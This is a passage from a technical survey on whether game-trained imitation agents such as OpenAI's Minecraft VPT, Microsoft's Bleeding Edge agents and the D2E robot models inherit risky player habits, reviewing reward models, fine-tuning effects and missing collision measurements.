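There is good evidence that the penalty preserved useful behaviour. In a run without it, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent never got past logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. The idea that the penalty also preserves dangerous behaviour is an inference from the formula. Testing it would mean comparing deaths, falls and attacks between agents of similar skill trained with and without the penalty.

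The form of the penalty may matter too. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, a Minecraft agent that practises inside a learned simulation of the game. DAIR.AI's summary of the paper describes a penalty that measures the divergence in the reverse direction, from the new policy to a cloned one. In the ledge example, the penalty for dropping the jump completely would then be only 0.69. This version makes it easier for the agent to abandon a habit, but still discourages it from trying actions that people rarely took.

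A designer can also reward an agent for staying alive. *From diamond mining to open world survival* reports promising results from fine-tuning a Minecraft agent explicitly for survival, which it describes as the first work to do so. A survival reward would discourage fatal falls, but it would not discourage the agent from harming animals or damaging other people's houses.

### BASALT: building without harming the village

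The BASALT competition asked Minecraft agents to avoid harming others. Its four tasks had no reward function, and people judged the agents by comparing videos of them two at a time. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reviews the 2022 competition, which 63 teams entered. The organisers provided VPT models and recordings of people doing the tasks.

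Two of the tasks took place in a village. In one, the agent had to build a house in the local style "without harming the village in the process". In the other, it had to build an animal pen next to one of the houses, with the instruction "Don't harm the village." The organisers' examples of harm were taking animals from existing pens, damaging houses or farms, and attacking villagers. However, the pen instructions let players kill any animals of the wrong kind that got in by accident. So a demonstrator who followed the rules could still record behaviour that nobody would want from a real farm robot.

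The table gives the judges' ratings for the village tasks and the average over all four tasks. The ratings come from TrueSkill, which calculates each agent's skill from its wins, losses and draws. Higher scores are better.

| Agent | How it used VPT | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better human expert | Not applicable | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| GoUp (first place) | To move around, with scripts and image detectors for the rest | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
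| UniTeam (second place) | To find similar moments in the recordings and copy the actions | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (third place) | As input to a smaller cloned policy | -0.20 | -0.18 | 0.06 |
| Organisers' baseline | Fine-tuned by behaviour cloning | -0.19 | -0.42 | -0.32 |
| Random agent | Not used | -1.14 | -1.16 | -1.35 |

The agents that used VPT did better than random button-pressing but far worse than the human experts. GoUp's good score for houses is weak evidence about cloned behaviour, because its programmers hand-coded the moves for building pillars, walls and doors.

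UniTeam's method shows how copying could cause harm even when the demonstrator did nothing wrong. Its agent searched for a recorded moment that resembled its own situation, then copied the expert's actions until the two situations differed too much or 128 steps had passed (6.4 seconds at Minecraft's 20 steps a second). The house task allowed players to break blocks they had put in the wrong place. An agent that copied those actions while facing a villager's house might knock a hole in it.

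The organisers later released the demonstrations and the judges' answers as a dataset, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues describe in *BEDD* (2023). For both village tasks, the judges answered a question about whether each player harmed the village. The paper compares the two human experts with the top two teams, the baseline and the random agent. No machine learning agent outperformed the humans on any of the judges' questions, including the one about harm.

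That result doesn't show how often the agents did damage. The paper plots the harm scores in a bar chart and gives no rates in the text, though the individual answers are public, so someone could count them. The question also covers very different acts, since taking one chicken and attacking a villager would both count as harm.

*BEDD* advises researchers to check that a random agent does badly on everything except avoiding harm. An agent that presses buttons at random may never reach a villager's house, while a competent one has many more chances to damage it. If a better policy does more harm than a worse one, the extra harm could therefore come from its competence rather than from reckless behavior in its training data.

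This also makes a matched test for inheritance harder to run. Comparing the baseline with a policy trained only on the same BASALT recordings could mislead, because Baker and colleagues found that policies trained from scratch did far worse at their house-building task. The policy trained without online video might be harmless because it couldn't do much. Comparing the baseline with a policy pretrained on careful players' video would avoid this problem. Minecraft suits this experiment because nobody gets hurt if the careless policy is dangerous.

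The demonstrations contain some accidents. About 95% of the 13,128 recorded episodes ended with the player choosing to stop, while in the rest the player died or ran out of time. In one, the player appeared in the world, fell into a ravine and died in less than five seconds. A researcher could identify most of these deaths from the released files and remove them before training. Falls that players survived would be much harder to find, because an episode with a ten-metre drop in the middle can still end in success.

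### Pan: learning goals from video

In July 2026 the robotics company Pantograph published Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model that can act only in Minecraft. *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) presents video games as a testing ground for robotics and says the company is working on general robot models that can act by themselves for hours. Alex, one of Pantograph's founders, wrote on the discussion site Hacker News that Pan had trained on about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video, roughly seven times as much as VPT. Alex describes real robots as "really just another video game" and expects a larger version of Pan to control them.

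Pan's training starts with video alone, whereas VPT needed an inverse dynamics model to infer the player's actions before cloning could begin. It uses a later frame as the goal for an earlier one, as researchers also do when training robots on play data. If a player walks through a forest to a village, the picture of the village becomes the goal for the walk. From many examples like this, the model learns to predict what comes next on the way to a goal. It also learns a *value function*, which here estimates roughly how likely the agent is to reach the goal. The model then learns to control the player from a smaller dataset with recorded actions.

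This lets the model learn from failures, because every clip is a successful example of reaching the place where it ends. Suppose a player misses a jump, falls into a valley and is badly hurt. With the last frame as the goal, the clip becomes a successful example of getting to the valley. The model could learn that falling is a good way to get down, although Pantograph does not report Pan doing this.

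This kind of value function reflects some risks. A player who dies and respawns somewhere else hasn't reached the valley, so a fall that is often fatal should get a low value. However, if a painful fall and a safe path are equally likely to get the player there, they get the same value. The row of hearts on a Minecraft screen could help distinguish them, since a goal picture with full health wouldn't match the view after a bad fall. But a robot's camera doesn't normally show how damaged the robot is.

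Pan's design might also help with the problem of copying people who are more skilled than the robot. Pantograph favours a value function that infers the player's skill and tendencies from the video so far. In principle, it could then give a difficult jump a high value for an expert and a low one for a clumsy robot. This would improve the estimate of whether the jump will work, but not of how bad a failed jump would be.

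According to Alex, Pan has learned to fight creepers, monsters that explode when they get close to a player. Approaching something that might explode is reasonable for a player who can respawn, but it would worry the owner of a robot that did the same. The company hasn't put Pan in a robot, so any effect on how a robot treats real hazards is speculation.

The person using Pan gives it a goal as a picture, so nobody needs to write a reward for each task. But the reward is also where a designer would normally put a penalty for doing harm. In the BASALT pen task, for example, a picture of a finished pen with two sheep in it would show the agent what to achieve, but not whether the sheep came from a field or from a villager's pen.

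## Bleeding Edge: an agent that copied all kinds of players

OpenAI's Minecraft videos came from people who chose to post them. Microsoft had a less selective source in Bleeding Edge, an online Xbox game in which two teams of four fight each other. The game's servers recorded matches for players to rewatch, and the recordings included everyone's button presses. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent to imitate 9,875 hours of this play without filtering out bad players.

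Jelley and colleagues expect any agent trained this way to imitate the undesirable behaviour of novice and malicious players as well as the rest. They compare it to a language model, which learns from all sorts of text and needs further training before it is useful. In their experiment, they used the usual steps of that further training to steer a cloned policy towards one of several player behaviours. They revised the paper in December 2025 to argue more broadly that agents should be trained like language models.

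### Three ways off an island

Each match begins on a small island. A player appears at one of four starting points and runs to one of three jump pads, which launch the player onto the main island. The trip takes a good agent about ten seconds. Any of the three jump pads can be a reasonable choice, depending on where the other team is, but the researchers wanted an agent that always took the same one.

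The cloned policy has 103 million parameters. Its only input is about the last three seconds of the game screen, sampled ten times a second. In 1,000 runs, it reached an exit 56% of the time, while random button-pressing essentially never did. It used the middle exit most often, as human players do, which fits how cloned policies tend to match the frequencies in their data.

The agent failed in 44% of runs, but this is weak evidence that it copied bad players. Jelley and colleagues mostly suspect a mismatch between training and testing. The recordings covered all thirteen characters, while the tests used only a ninja. The policy also started each test with an empty memory, whereas play in the recordings followed an opening animation.

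The team then fine-tuned the policy on 300 chosen recordings of the ninja reaching an exit, 100 for each exit. The success rate rose to 89%, with the runs split fairly evenly between the exits.

A policy trained only on those 300 recordings failed about 20% of the time, roughly twice as often as the pretrained one. When the pretrained agent missed the jump pad and hit the wall behind it, it could turn around and try again, while the other agent kept running into the wall. None of the 300 recordings showed this recovery, so the pretrained agent probably learned it from the unfiltered play.

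This supports the idea that messy play can teach a robot to recover from mistakes, although Jelley and colleagues describe their evidence for the recovery as anecdotal. The recovery also suggests that behaviour from pretraining can survive fine-tuning on data that doesn't contain it, so a bad habit might survive too.

### Scoring runs by comparison

The team needed a reward that would make the agent prefer one exit. They could have written one by hand, but wanted a method that would also work for preferences that are hard to put into code. They recorded 2,400 runs of the fine-tuned policy and set aside 1,400 for testing. A script then compared pairs of runs from the remaining 1,000. It ranked runs to the preferred exit above runs to other exits, and ranked runs that reached no exit lowest. Within each group, it ranked shorter runs higher.

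A *reward model* learns from such comparisons to give each run a score. Let $\hat r(\tau)$ be the score of a run $\tau$, and let $\tau_w$ and $\tau_l$ be the winner and loser of a comparison. The loss, summed over all the comparisons, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\tau_w,\,\tau_l)} \ln \sigma\big(\hat r(\tau_w) - \hat r(\tau_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into the probability that the first run wins. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if the two runs have equal scores, 0.13 if the winner's score is 2 points higher, and 2.13 if it is 2 points lower, so training pushes winners' scores above losers' scores.

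Jelley and colleagues built their best reward models on top of the fine-tuned policy, so that the models could use what the policy had already learned about the game. Trained on about 100 comparisons, which a person could make in less than an hour, these models correctly predicted more than 90% of the preferences between test runs.

For safety, 100 comparisons may be far too few, because comparing just fifteen runs in every possible pair gives 105 comparisons. If a policy does something dangerous in 1% of its runs, there is an 86% chance that it won't do so in any of those fifteen.

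A comparison also doesn't record how much worse the losing run was, so a run that was a second slower gets the same label as one that ended in a fall off a cliff. Suppose a reward model gives a fast run a score of 1, a slow and careful run 0.9, and a fall 0. An agent maximising its average score should take the fast route whenever the chance of falling is below 10%, but the robot in the earlier repair example could accept only about a 0.14% chance of failure. A reward model can therefore rank every run correctly and still encourage far too much risk.

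### Why the agent struggled to go right

The team trained the agent with REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent plays a run, the reward model scores it, and training makes the actions in high-scoring runs more likely. The agent played 9,600 runs, or about a day of game time. Training changed only the last part of the network, which is probably why the team didn't need a drift penalty like the one OpenAI used in Minecraft.

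This worked for the left exit with every reward model, but it took most of the day. To speed it up, the team added a step they call *preference fine-tuning*. They scored the runs used to train the reward model, kept the top 20%, and trained the policy to copy those before starting reinforcement learning.

The right exit should have been about as easy to reach, but without the extra step, the agent reached it only about 40% of the time after a day of training. Only 1% of the fine-tuned policy's successful runs to the right exit began on the right-hand side, even though half of all runs started there.

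If about 30% of runs ended at the right exit (a third of 89%), then roughly 3 runs in 1,000 both started on the right and ended there, or about one in 170 of the runs that started on the right. REINFORCE can only strengthen actions that the policy tries, so it had very few of these runs to learn from. An agent that mastered the task only from the left-hand starting points would succeed at most half the time, which is consistent with the 40% result.

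The original cloned policy had taken more varied routes. When the team skipped the fine-tuning on 300 recordings and applied reinforcement learning directly to that policy, it learned to go left or right more evenly, but it learned more slowly and had a lower final success rate. Fine-tuning on the chosen recordings had made the agent more successful on average but had nearly removed a behaviour the team needed later. Preference fine-tuning restored enough of that behaviour for the agent to reach either exit on nearly every run.

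The lopsided runs may also have led to causal confusion in some of the reward models. As a baseline, the team trained weaker reward models that didn't build on the policy, and their accuracy for the right exit fell to about 20% with more training comparisons. Jelley and colleagues suggest that these models had learned to favour short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful right-hand runs began.

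*Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (2025) proves a more general version of the problem. In some environments, standard cloning sometimes produces a policy that never tries one of the demonstrator's actions because the recordings didn't include it. If reinforcement learning relies on running that policy, it can't discover that the action was better. Reinforcement learning can also narrow a policy's behaviour, which Hamid, Orney and colleagues call a critical failure mode in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*. *From Prior to Pro* (2026) notes that researchers have studied cloning more as a way to imitate than as preparation for reinforcement learning.

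This problem could also affect efforts to make a robot safer. Suppose engineers fine-tune a robot on its fastest successful runs and later add a reward for keeping away from ledges. If the robot has stopped taking the longer route around them, the new reward can't reinforce that route. Engineers would be wise to keep some slow, careful demonstrations in the fine-tuning data, even if they lower the robot's average speed.

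### From choosing an exit to avoiding harm

The experiment shows that engineers can make a cloned policy choose one common behaviour over others. Avoiding harm is harder to train for, because while a script can check which exit an agent reached, it may take a person to notice that a robot nearly hit someone, and people make mistakes and disagree. Jelley and colleagues acknowledge that they used synthetic preferences and that real feedback could be noisier.

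Their ranking also favours shorter runs. That makes sense for a trip across an island, but it could reward a robot for taking shortcuts close to a drop. The final tests measured only which exit the agent reached, so it could still have had other habits copied from novice or malicious players when it joined the fight on the main island.

*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) applies much the same method to robots, learning a reward from human preferences and using it to fine-tune a pretrained policy. For serious hazards, engineers would probably want to combine this method with explicit safety constraints.

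### Were the copies more aggressive than the players?

Another Microsoft team (Sharma, Davidson and colleagues, 2024) compared how people and a cloned agent behave in the game's fights in *Toward Human-AI Alignment in Large-Scale Multi-Player Games*. They trained a separate policy with about 222 million parameters on 7,907 hours of Bleeding Edge, then compared people and agents on three axes: fight or flight, explore or exploit, and playing alone or with teammates.

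Their method finds moments when a player could do either of two things and records what happens next. For example, if a player is moving towards a nearby enemy who has more than half their health left, dealing damage counts as fighting, and moving away while the enemy is still fairly close counts as fleeing. Sharma and colleagues used four such pairs of options for fight or flight and compared how often players completed each option.

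| Axis | Human players | Cloned agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fight or flight | All leaned towards flight, but some fought more than others | Almost always leaned towards flight and seldom fought |
| Explore or exploit | Mostly headed straight for objectives, with clear differences between people | Headed towards and away from objectives about equally often |
| Time spent alone, playing the character Daemon | 44% | 74% |

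The clone attacked less than people did, although one might expect it to attack more if gameplay made agents reckless. However, the fight-or-flight measure can't separate caution from incompetence, because an agent that aims badly or wanders past its enemies will also deal little damage and often move away.

The test conditions were also unusual. The agent started from a moment in a real match and played for one minute while the other seven characters repeated their last recorded action. A teammate who had been running forward kept running forward, which may explain some of the time the agent spent alone. The 116 "AI players" on the fight-or-flight axis were all runs of one policy, so it isn't surprising that they varied less than 123 different people.

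The axes may be more useful for choosing training data. Sharma and colleagues suggest grouping players by style and fine-tuning a different agent on each group. A group that rarely took unnecessary fights could provide the careful gameplay needed for a matched test of inheritance. Picking the highest scorers probably wouldn't produce such a group, because differences in style did not correspond to differences in score.

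The same person can also be careful in one situation and aggressive in another. Of 23 people who had played at least three games with each of two characters, 11 switched between the fighting and fleeing groups when they changed character. People also fought more when teammates were nearby. Researchers who want examples of careful play would therefore do better to assess how people play in each situation than to select players they consider careful.

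### Does a bigger model copy more sensibly?

Sharma and colleagues' agent was a proof of concept, and a larger model trained on more data might have played much better. In *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger policies suffer less from causal confusion. They collected more than 8,300 hours of play from experienced players in over 40 games, including Doom, Grand Theft Auto V and Goat Simulator, and trained policies with 150 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

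They began with a toy version of the brake-light problem. A small network sees whether there is an obstacle ahead, whether the brake was on a moment ago, and three random numbers. It has to decide whether to brake. Obstacles stay in view for several steps, so the brake light and braking usually go together. Yue and colleagues measured how well each network had separated the two with

$$c = \ln p(\text{brake} \mid \text{obstacle, no light}) - \ln p(\text{brake} \mid \text{no obstacle, light})$$

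A network that brakes with probability 0.9 in the first case and 0.1 in the second scores about 2.2. One that uses only the light gets a negative score. Networks with more layers learned to respond to the obstacle faster. A network with no hidden layers made no progress, even though it could represent the right answer.

Full-sized games have no simple list of causes, so Yue and colleagues used a rougher test. The policies receive both the screen and the player's previous actions as input, and a policy can predict well just by repeating the last key press. The team replaced about half the frames with frames from other scenes in the same game, kept the actions the same, and measured how much the policy's predictions changed. A bigger change means the policy relies more on the screen. This score rose with model size and the amount of data, except when the dataset was very small.

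That should prevent some accidents, since a robot that keeps walking mainly because it was already walking will walk off a ledge. But the score doesn't show whether a policy uses the right part of the image. The robot that found the bowl instead of the cup would also change its predictions if someone swapped the frames. The score also kept rising after models had begun to overfit their training data, so a high score doesn't guarantee a good policy.

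A policy that relies on the right causes can still take risks. If players jump whenever they see a gap, the gap causes the jump, and a policy that learns this will jump at gaps too. It may copy risky players more faithfully than one that relies on the wrong causes. Yue and colleagues found that doubling the data brings the 1.2-billion-parameter model's loss about 15% closer to the lowest loss it could reach. A lower loss means the model copies the players more closely, including the risks they take. Jelley, Cao and colleagues likewise say on the project page for *Aligning Agents like LLMs* that scaling up doesn't give an agent a way to tell expert behaviour from novice behaviour.

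Evidence on collisions is limited. People who didn't know which model they were watching counted faults in recordings of Doom and Quake, including bumping into walls, missing targets and standing idle. The rates below come from adding up the published counts. The lap times come from a separate hovercraft game.

| Parameters | Wall collisions per minute | All faults per minute | Average hovercraft lap |
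|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 1.5 | 4.0 | 41.1 seconds |
| 300 million | 1.4 | 3.8 | 41.7 seconds |
| 600 million | 1.2 | 3.3 | 38.1 seconds |
| 1.2 billion | 1.3 | 2.8 | 36.8 seconds |

The largest model made about 30% fewer faults per minute than the smallest and finished its laps faster, but it hit walls almost as often. Each model had only 18 to 27 collisions, so chance could hide a modest improvement. Walking into a wall in Doom does no damage, so the models may have copied some of these collisions from players who had no reason to avoid them. Others were probably bad steering.

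Another test by Yue and colleagues suggests how cloning could lose a player's precautions. To get through a maze in Quake, the agent had to press three red buttons. It often missed at least one, and the team thinks this is because skipping a button barely changes the behaviour it is copying. A careful player's glance over a ledge is just as brief, so a policy could drop it and still predict almost every key press correctly. The agent succeeded much more often when it was given the instruction "press the red button". An instruction to check for a drop might help in the same way, but the model can follow only simple instructions similar to those in its training data.

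## Desktop games as training for robot arms and navigation

The Minecraft and Bleeding Edge agents acted only in the games they learned from. In *D2E*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025; published at ICLR 2026) trained a model on recordings of people playing ordinary desktop games, then fine-tuned it to control robots. In *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, Shan, Jin and colleagues (2026) later used many of the same recordings to compare one robot model with and without a stage of game training. In both studies, robots usually succeeded more often after training on games, but neither study measured whether they also caused more accidents.

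### Thirty-one games in a month

Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games in a month. Choi and colleagues compare this with DROID, a robot dataset of similar size that took 50 people at 13 institutions a year to collect. For training, Choi and colleagues used 259 hours from 20 of the games. The shooting game Apex Legends contributed the most (25.8 hours), followed by Euro Truck Simulator 2 (19.7 hours). Cyberpunk 2077 contributed 14.6 hours and Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V) contributed 11.7 hours.

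The stakes differ a lot between these games. A GTA V player who dies reappears outside a hospital with slightly less money, so driving into oncoming traffic can be a sensible way to save time. Euro Truck Simulator 2 fines players for running red lights and charges them for repairs. Training one policy on each game would be a rough test of whether the stakes affect how much risk a policy learns to take, although the games also differ in graphics and vehicle handling.

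The players had some freedom but followed prompts covering navigation, combat and resource management. Reviewers checked that the recorded behaviour was realistic, and the recordings were also checked for corrupted files and private information. None of these checks would remove a realistic recording of a player driving off a bridge.

The team added 1,055 hours of YouTube footage of the same 20 games. They searched for each game's title plus "no commentary", which tends to find gameplay without talking or editing.

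### Turning video into key presses

The YouTube videos don't show the player's inputs, so the team needed an inverse dynamics model to infer them, as OpenAI had needed for Minecraft. Such models usually predict an action at fixed intervals, for example every 50 milliseconds, even when the player does nothing. The D2E model instead produces a list of events, each with a type, a time to the nearest 10 milliseconds and details such as a mouse movement of 2 pixels right and 19 up. Screen images are also events, so the model can process what the player saw and did in the order it happened.

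If $o_t$ is the screen at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the player's action, the training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln P_\theta\big(a_t \mid o_{1:\min(t+\tau,\,T)},\; a_{1:t-1}\big)$$

This loss resembles the behaviour cloning loss, except that the model also sees the screen for a short time $\tau$ after the action. The team set $\tau$ to 100 milliseconds, which is usually long enough for a key press to have a visible effect. On six games, seeing the screen after the action raised average keyboard accuracy from 39% to 73%. Without it, the predicted mouse movements were almost uncorrelated with the real ones.

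The labels may be less accurate than that suggests. Shan and colleagues tested the public D2E model on six games by dividing time into 50-millisecond slots and checking whether the predicted key events matched the player's exactly. Among slots where the player pressed or released a key, or the model predicted it, the model was right only 16% of the time. The figure rose to 70% when slots with no actual or predicted key events were also counted as correct. They do not know which scoring method produced the published figures. If the 16% figure better reflects the labels' accuracy, a policy trained on the YouTube labels would learn from an inaccurate record of what players did, including their risky moves.

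Short pauses remain in the event list as gaps between timestamps, but the D2E team removed long stretches without input, and Shan and colleagues dropped about 6% of their candidate samples because the player did nothing in the following second. These filters, like those used for Counter-Strike and Minecraft, may have removed some moments when players were waiting out of caution.

### From games to robots

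Choi and colleagues started with InternVL3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text. They made three versions: one with no game training, one trained on the 259 hours of recorded play, and one trained first on the YouTube footage and then on the recorded play. They then fine-tuned all three on robot demonstrations and tested them on two simulated benchmarks.

The first benchmark, *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), tests a robot arm on tasks such as putting a bowl on a stove. It provides 50 demonstrations per task, which experts recorded by steering the arm with a 3D mouse. The D2E team used four suites of ten tasks each and ran each policy 500 times per suite.

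The second benchmark tests navigation. In *CANVAS* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2024), a person sketches a route on a map, and the robot has to follow it using its front camera. Some sketches are deliberately misleading and run through walls or objects, so the robot has to find a sensible way around them.

| Success rate | No games | Recorded play | YouTube footage, then recorded play |
|---|---|---|---|
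| LIBERO, all tasks | 84.8% | 96.6% | 92.2% |
| LIBERO, long tasks | 54.2% | 93.6% | 87.2% |
| CANVAS, all runs | 75.3% | 75.3% | 83.3% |
| CANVAS, orchard | 46.7% | 53.3% | 73.3% |
| CANVAS, pavement | 56.7% | 73.3% | 76.7% |

The paper's two main results, 96.6% on LIBERO and 83.3% on CANVAS, come from different versions of the model. Adding YouTube footage improved navigation but worsened the arm's performance. Choi and colleagues suggest that an arm needs precise examples, while navigation depends more on high-level planning.

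About five-sixths of the gain on LIBERO came from the long tasks. On CANVAS, the version trained with YouTube footage succeeded in 45 of 60 runs in the orchard and on the pavement, compared with 31 for the version trained without games. In the other three environments it did slightly worse, succeeding in 80 of 90 runs compared with 82.

The team also tried one task on a physical robot arm, which had to pick up a blue cube and put it in a white box. After fine-tuning on 208 demonstrations, the success rate over 30 runs was 70% without game training and 80% with it. The difference is only three runs and could easily be chance. Dropping a cube does little damage, so this task would be almost no test of safety even with many more runs.

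### The missing collision count

*D2E* doesn't report collision rates with or without game pretraining, although they would be the closest measure to a hazard rate in this experiment. The *CANVAS* paper measures collisions separately from success, as well as how far the robot strays from the path a person drove and how often it breaks rules such as the requirement to use crossings.

The success rates don't show how many runs had collisions. The *CANVAS* paper defines success as reaching the target without a collision while respecting the rules, but its own results don't fit that definition. With accurate sketches in the orchard, its smaller model succeeded in 73% of runs and collided in 60%, so at least a third of the runs must have counted as successes despite a collision. The 22 successes in 30 orchard runs therefore don't limit collisions to the other 8 runs, and a robot that reached its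 destination more often after training on games could have hit things just as often as before, or more.

The policy trained without games also learned from people who could crash without damaging anything, because the CANVAS training data consist of 48 hours of people steering a virtual robot through a simulator. All three policies could have inherited some carelessness from these drivers, so comparing them would show only what the games added.

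Choi and colleagues released their pretrained models, so another laboratory could count the collisions. If about 20% of runs ended in a collision, the difference between two policies would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 150 runs per policy. The laboratory would need about 1,100 runs per policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25%, which is practical in a simulator.

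LIBERO is even less informative about harm. A run ends as soon as the task's goal conditions are met, and for "put the bowl on the stove" those conditions describe where the bowl is. The arm could knock over the wine bottle in the same scene and still get a perfect score. To measure a hazard rate, researchers could have the simulator record hard contacts and count how often the arm disturbs objects that aren't part of the task.

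### The same robot model with and without games

Shan and colleagues began with InternVLA-A1.5, a model that could already control robots. They trained one copy on 223 hours of D2E's human gameplay recordings, without the YouTube footage. They then fine-tuned that copy and an unchanged one on the same LIBERO demonstrations with the same settings, producing a separate policy for each suite.

During the game stage, the model was trained to use up to a second of recent play to predict the player's next key presses and mouse movements, and what the screen would look like over the following second. For the screen prediction, called *foresight*, the model produced signals to guide a separate video-generating model, whose weights stayed fixed. The team blocked the foresight part from seeing the player's upcoming key presses, because a robot wouldn't have that information when choosing what to do.

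| LIBERO suite | Successes in 500 runs, no games | Successes in 500 runs, with games | Tasks improved | Tasks worsened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 417 | 463 | 7 | 1 |
| Object | 460 | 494 | 7 | 0 |
| Goal | 442 | 443 | 3 | 6 |
| Long | 399 | 411 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 1,718 of 2,000 (85.90%) | 1,811 of 2,000 (90.55%) | 24 | 10 |

Success rates on the remaining six tasks did not change. The success rate for putting two mugs on the correct plates improved the most, from 14 of 50 runs to 30, or 32 percentage points. The rate for putting alphabet soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell the most, from 42 of 50 runs to 24, or 36 points.

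The soup result is hard to explain. The policies trained with games were better at putting either item in a basket alone, and at the combination of soup and cream cheese. Chance in the test runs is unlikely to explain a drop of 18 successes in 50 runs, even allowing for this being the worst of 40 tasks. But Shan and colleagues trained only one policy per suite with games and one without, so repeating the training might give a different result. The scores also don't distinguish failed runs that ended in a harmless delay from those that ended with a tin on the floor.

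Shan and colleagues acknowledge another limitation of the comparison. The copy trained on games received 12,400 additional training updates, and they did not separate the effect of that extra training from the effect of the game data. Giving the other copy the same number of updates on non-game data, such as more robot data or videos of people cooking, would help separate the two effects.

The gains also came on different tasks in the two studies. Training on recorded play raised success on the long tasks by 39 points in *D2E* but by only 2.4 in the later study, where most of the gain came from the Spatial and Object suites. The teams used many of the same recordings, so the effect of games seems to depend heavily on the starting model and the training method. A safety result for one robot model may therefore not apply to another that learned from the same players.

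With a count of unsafe events and a control for the extra training, this comparison would come close to a matched test for inheritance.

### Reasons to expect the habits to disappear

Shan and colleagues switch off the motor-control part of the loss during the game stage, so the model is never trained to match a key press, such as the space bar, to a particular arm movement. Afterwards, they keep the trained weights but restore the model's usual way of controlling a robot.

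In *D2E*, the arm policy outputs continuous movements, and the navigation policy chooses *waypoints*, the next few positions the robot should drive to. Neither outputs key presses, so the robots can't inherit risk-taking in the simplest way, by repeating a gamer's button presses.

Fine-tuning also gives the policy better examples. The LIBERO demonstrations come from experts, and the D2E team removed the failed ones. Shan and colleagues trained the policy on each suite's demonstrations about nine times over. In situations that resemble those demonstrations, the robot should mostly do what the experts did, regardless of what it learned from GTA V.

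Many gaming habits, such as jumping off roofs or driving on the wrong side of the road, also have no obvious equivalent for a robot arm working over a table. The arm could still move too fast or pass too close to a glass, but it is unclear why training on Apex Legends gameplay would lead to that.

### Reasons to expect them to survive

A risky habit can be a choice about where to go, which doesn't depend on the controls. A GTA V player looks at the road ahead and decides how closely to pass a parked car, and the CANVAS robot also looks ahead to decide where to go next. If the model has learned from games that paths usually run very close to obstacles, it might choose waypoints that leave too little room. Inheriting risky habits is therefore more plausible for navigation than for an arm, but without a collision count this is speculation.

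Foresight could preserve a player's choices even though it involves no key presses. If a player runs towards a ledge, the model has to predict the next second of video, including whether the player stops or jumps, without seeing the player's upcoming actions. Training therefore encourages it to learn that players tend to jump. The same part of the model then goes into the robot policy and is fine-tuned on robot video.

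The effect of YouTube footage in *D2E* is the best evidence that something learned from games survives later training. Both game-trained versions went through the 259 hours of recorded play three times and then had the same robot fine-tuning. They differed only in that one had first gone through the YouTube footage once. That version scored 4.4 points lower on LIBERO and 8 points higher on CANVAS. Some of that could be luck, since Choi and colleagues give a single score for each version, but it suggests that an early round of gameplay can affect a robot after two more rounds of training.

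Sun and colleagues' household policies and the Bleeding Edge agent likewise kept some effects of pretraining after fine-tuning. However, Liu and colleagues found that basic pretraining on a large set of demonstrations sometimes made a robot worse at learning a later series of tasks.

The method of fine-tuning may affect how much remains. For LIBERO, the D2E team used *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves a layer's original weights $W$ unchanged and trains a small correction:

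$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, $W$ has a million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ have 64,000 between them in the team's setting. The weights learned from games are still there after fine-tuning, but a small correction can change a policy's behaviour a great deal, so they may no longer shape what the policy does. For CANVAS, the team allowed every weight to change, as Shan and colleagues did for nearly all of their robot model.

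Habits learned from games may be most likely to reappear in situations missing from the robot demonstrations, because fine-tuning changes behaviour there only as a side effect. The *CANVAS* paper compares models with and without pretraining on images and text. Pretraining raised success from 93% to 100% in a simulated office that the training data covered, but from 50% to 67% in a simulated gallery that it didn't cover. In a real office, pretraining raised success from 53% to 63%. The pretraining didn't use games, but if game-trained weights behave similarly, they would influence the robot most where it has the fewest careful demonstrations.

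The evidence makes it fairly likely that gameplay has some lasting effect on a robot, even when only the weights carry over. It is still unknown whether that effect includes risk-taking, because all of these experiments measured success. A collision test should include places missing from the robot's demonstrations, since a policy that behaves like the experts in a familiar office could still behave like a gamer in an unfamiliar one.

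The amount of robot training after the games probably matters too. The LIBERO suites average nearly an hour of demonstrations each, and CANVAS has 48 hours. General Intuition's walking robot had only eight minutes of fine-tuning, which leaves much less opportunity to replace a gamer's habits.

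## General Intuition: a walking robot trained on shared game clips

General Intuition, a New York company, trains its models largely on clips that gamers share online. In 2026 it showed one of them steering a four-legged robot among people in an office after only eight minutes of robot data. Mobilegamer.biz's *General Intuition raises $220m at $6.2bn valuation, trains AI on gameplay clips* (2026) reports that the company is aiming at robotics and autonomous driving.

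### Clips with the actions attached

The clips come from Medal, a sister company whose software runs in the background while people play. When players want to keep something that just happened, they press a button and Medal saves the last 15, 30 or 60 seconds. More than 17 million people use it each month, and they are on track to upload 3 billion clips a year. At 30 seconds each, that would be 25 million hours, or more than 350 times as much footage as OpenAI used for its Minecraft agent. Players can opt out at any time, and Medal says this also removes their past data.

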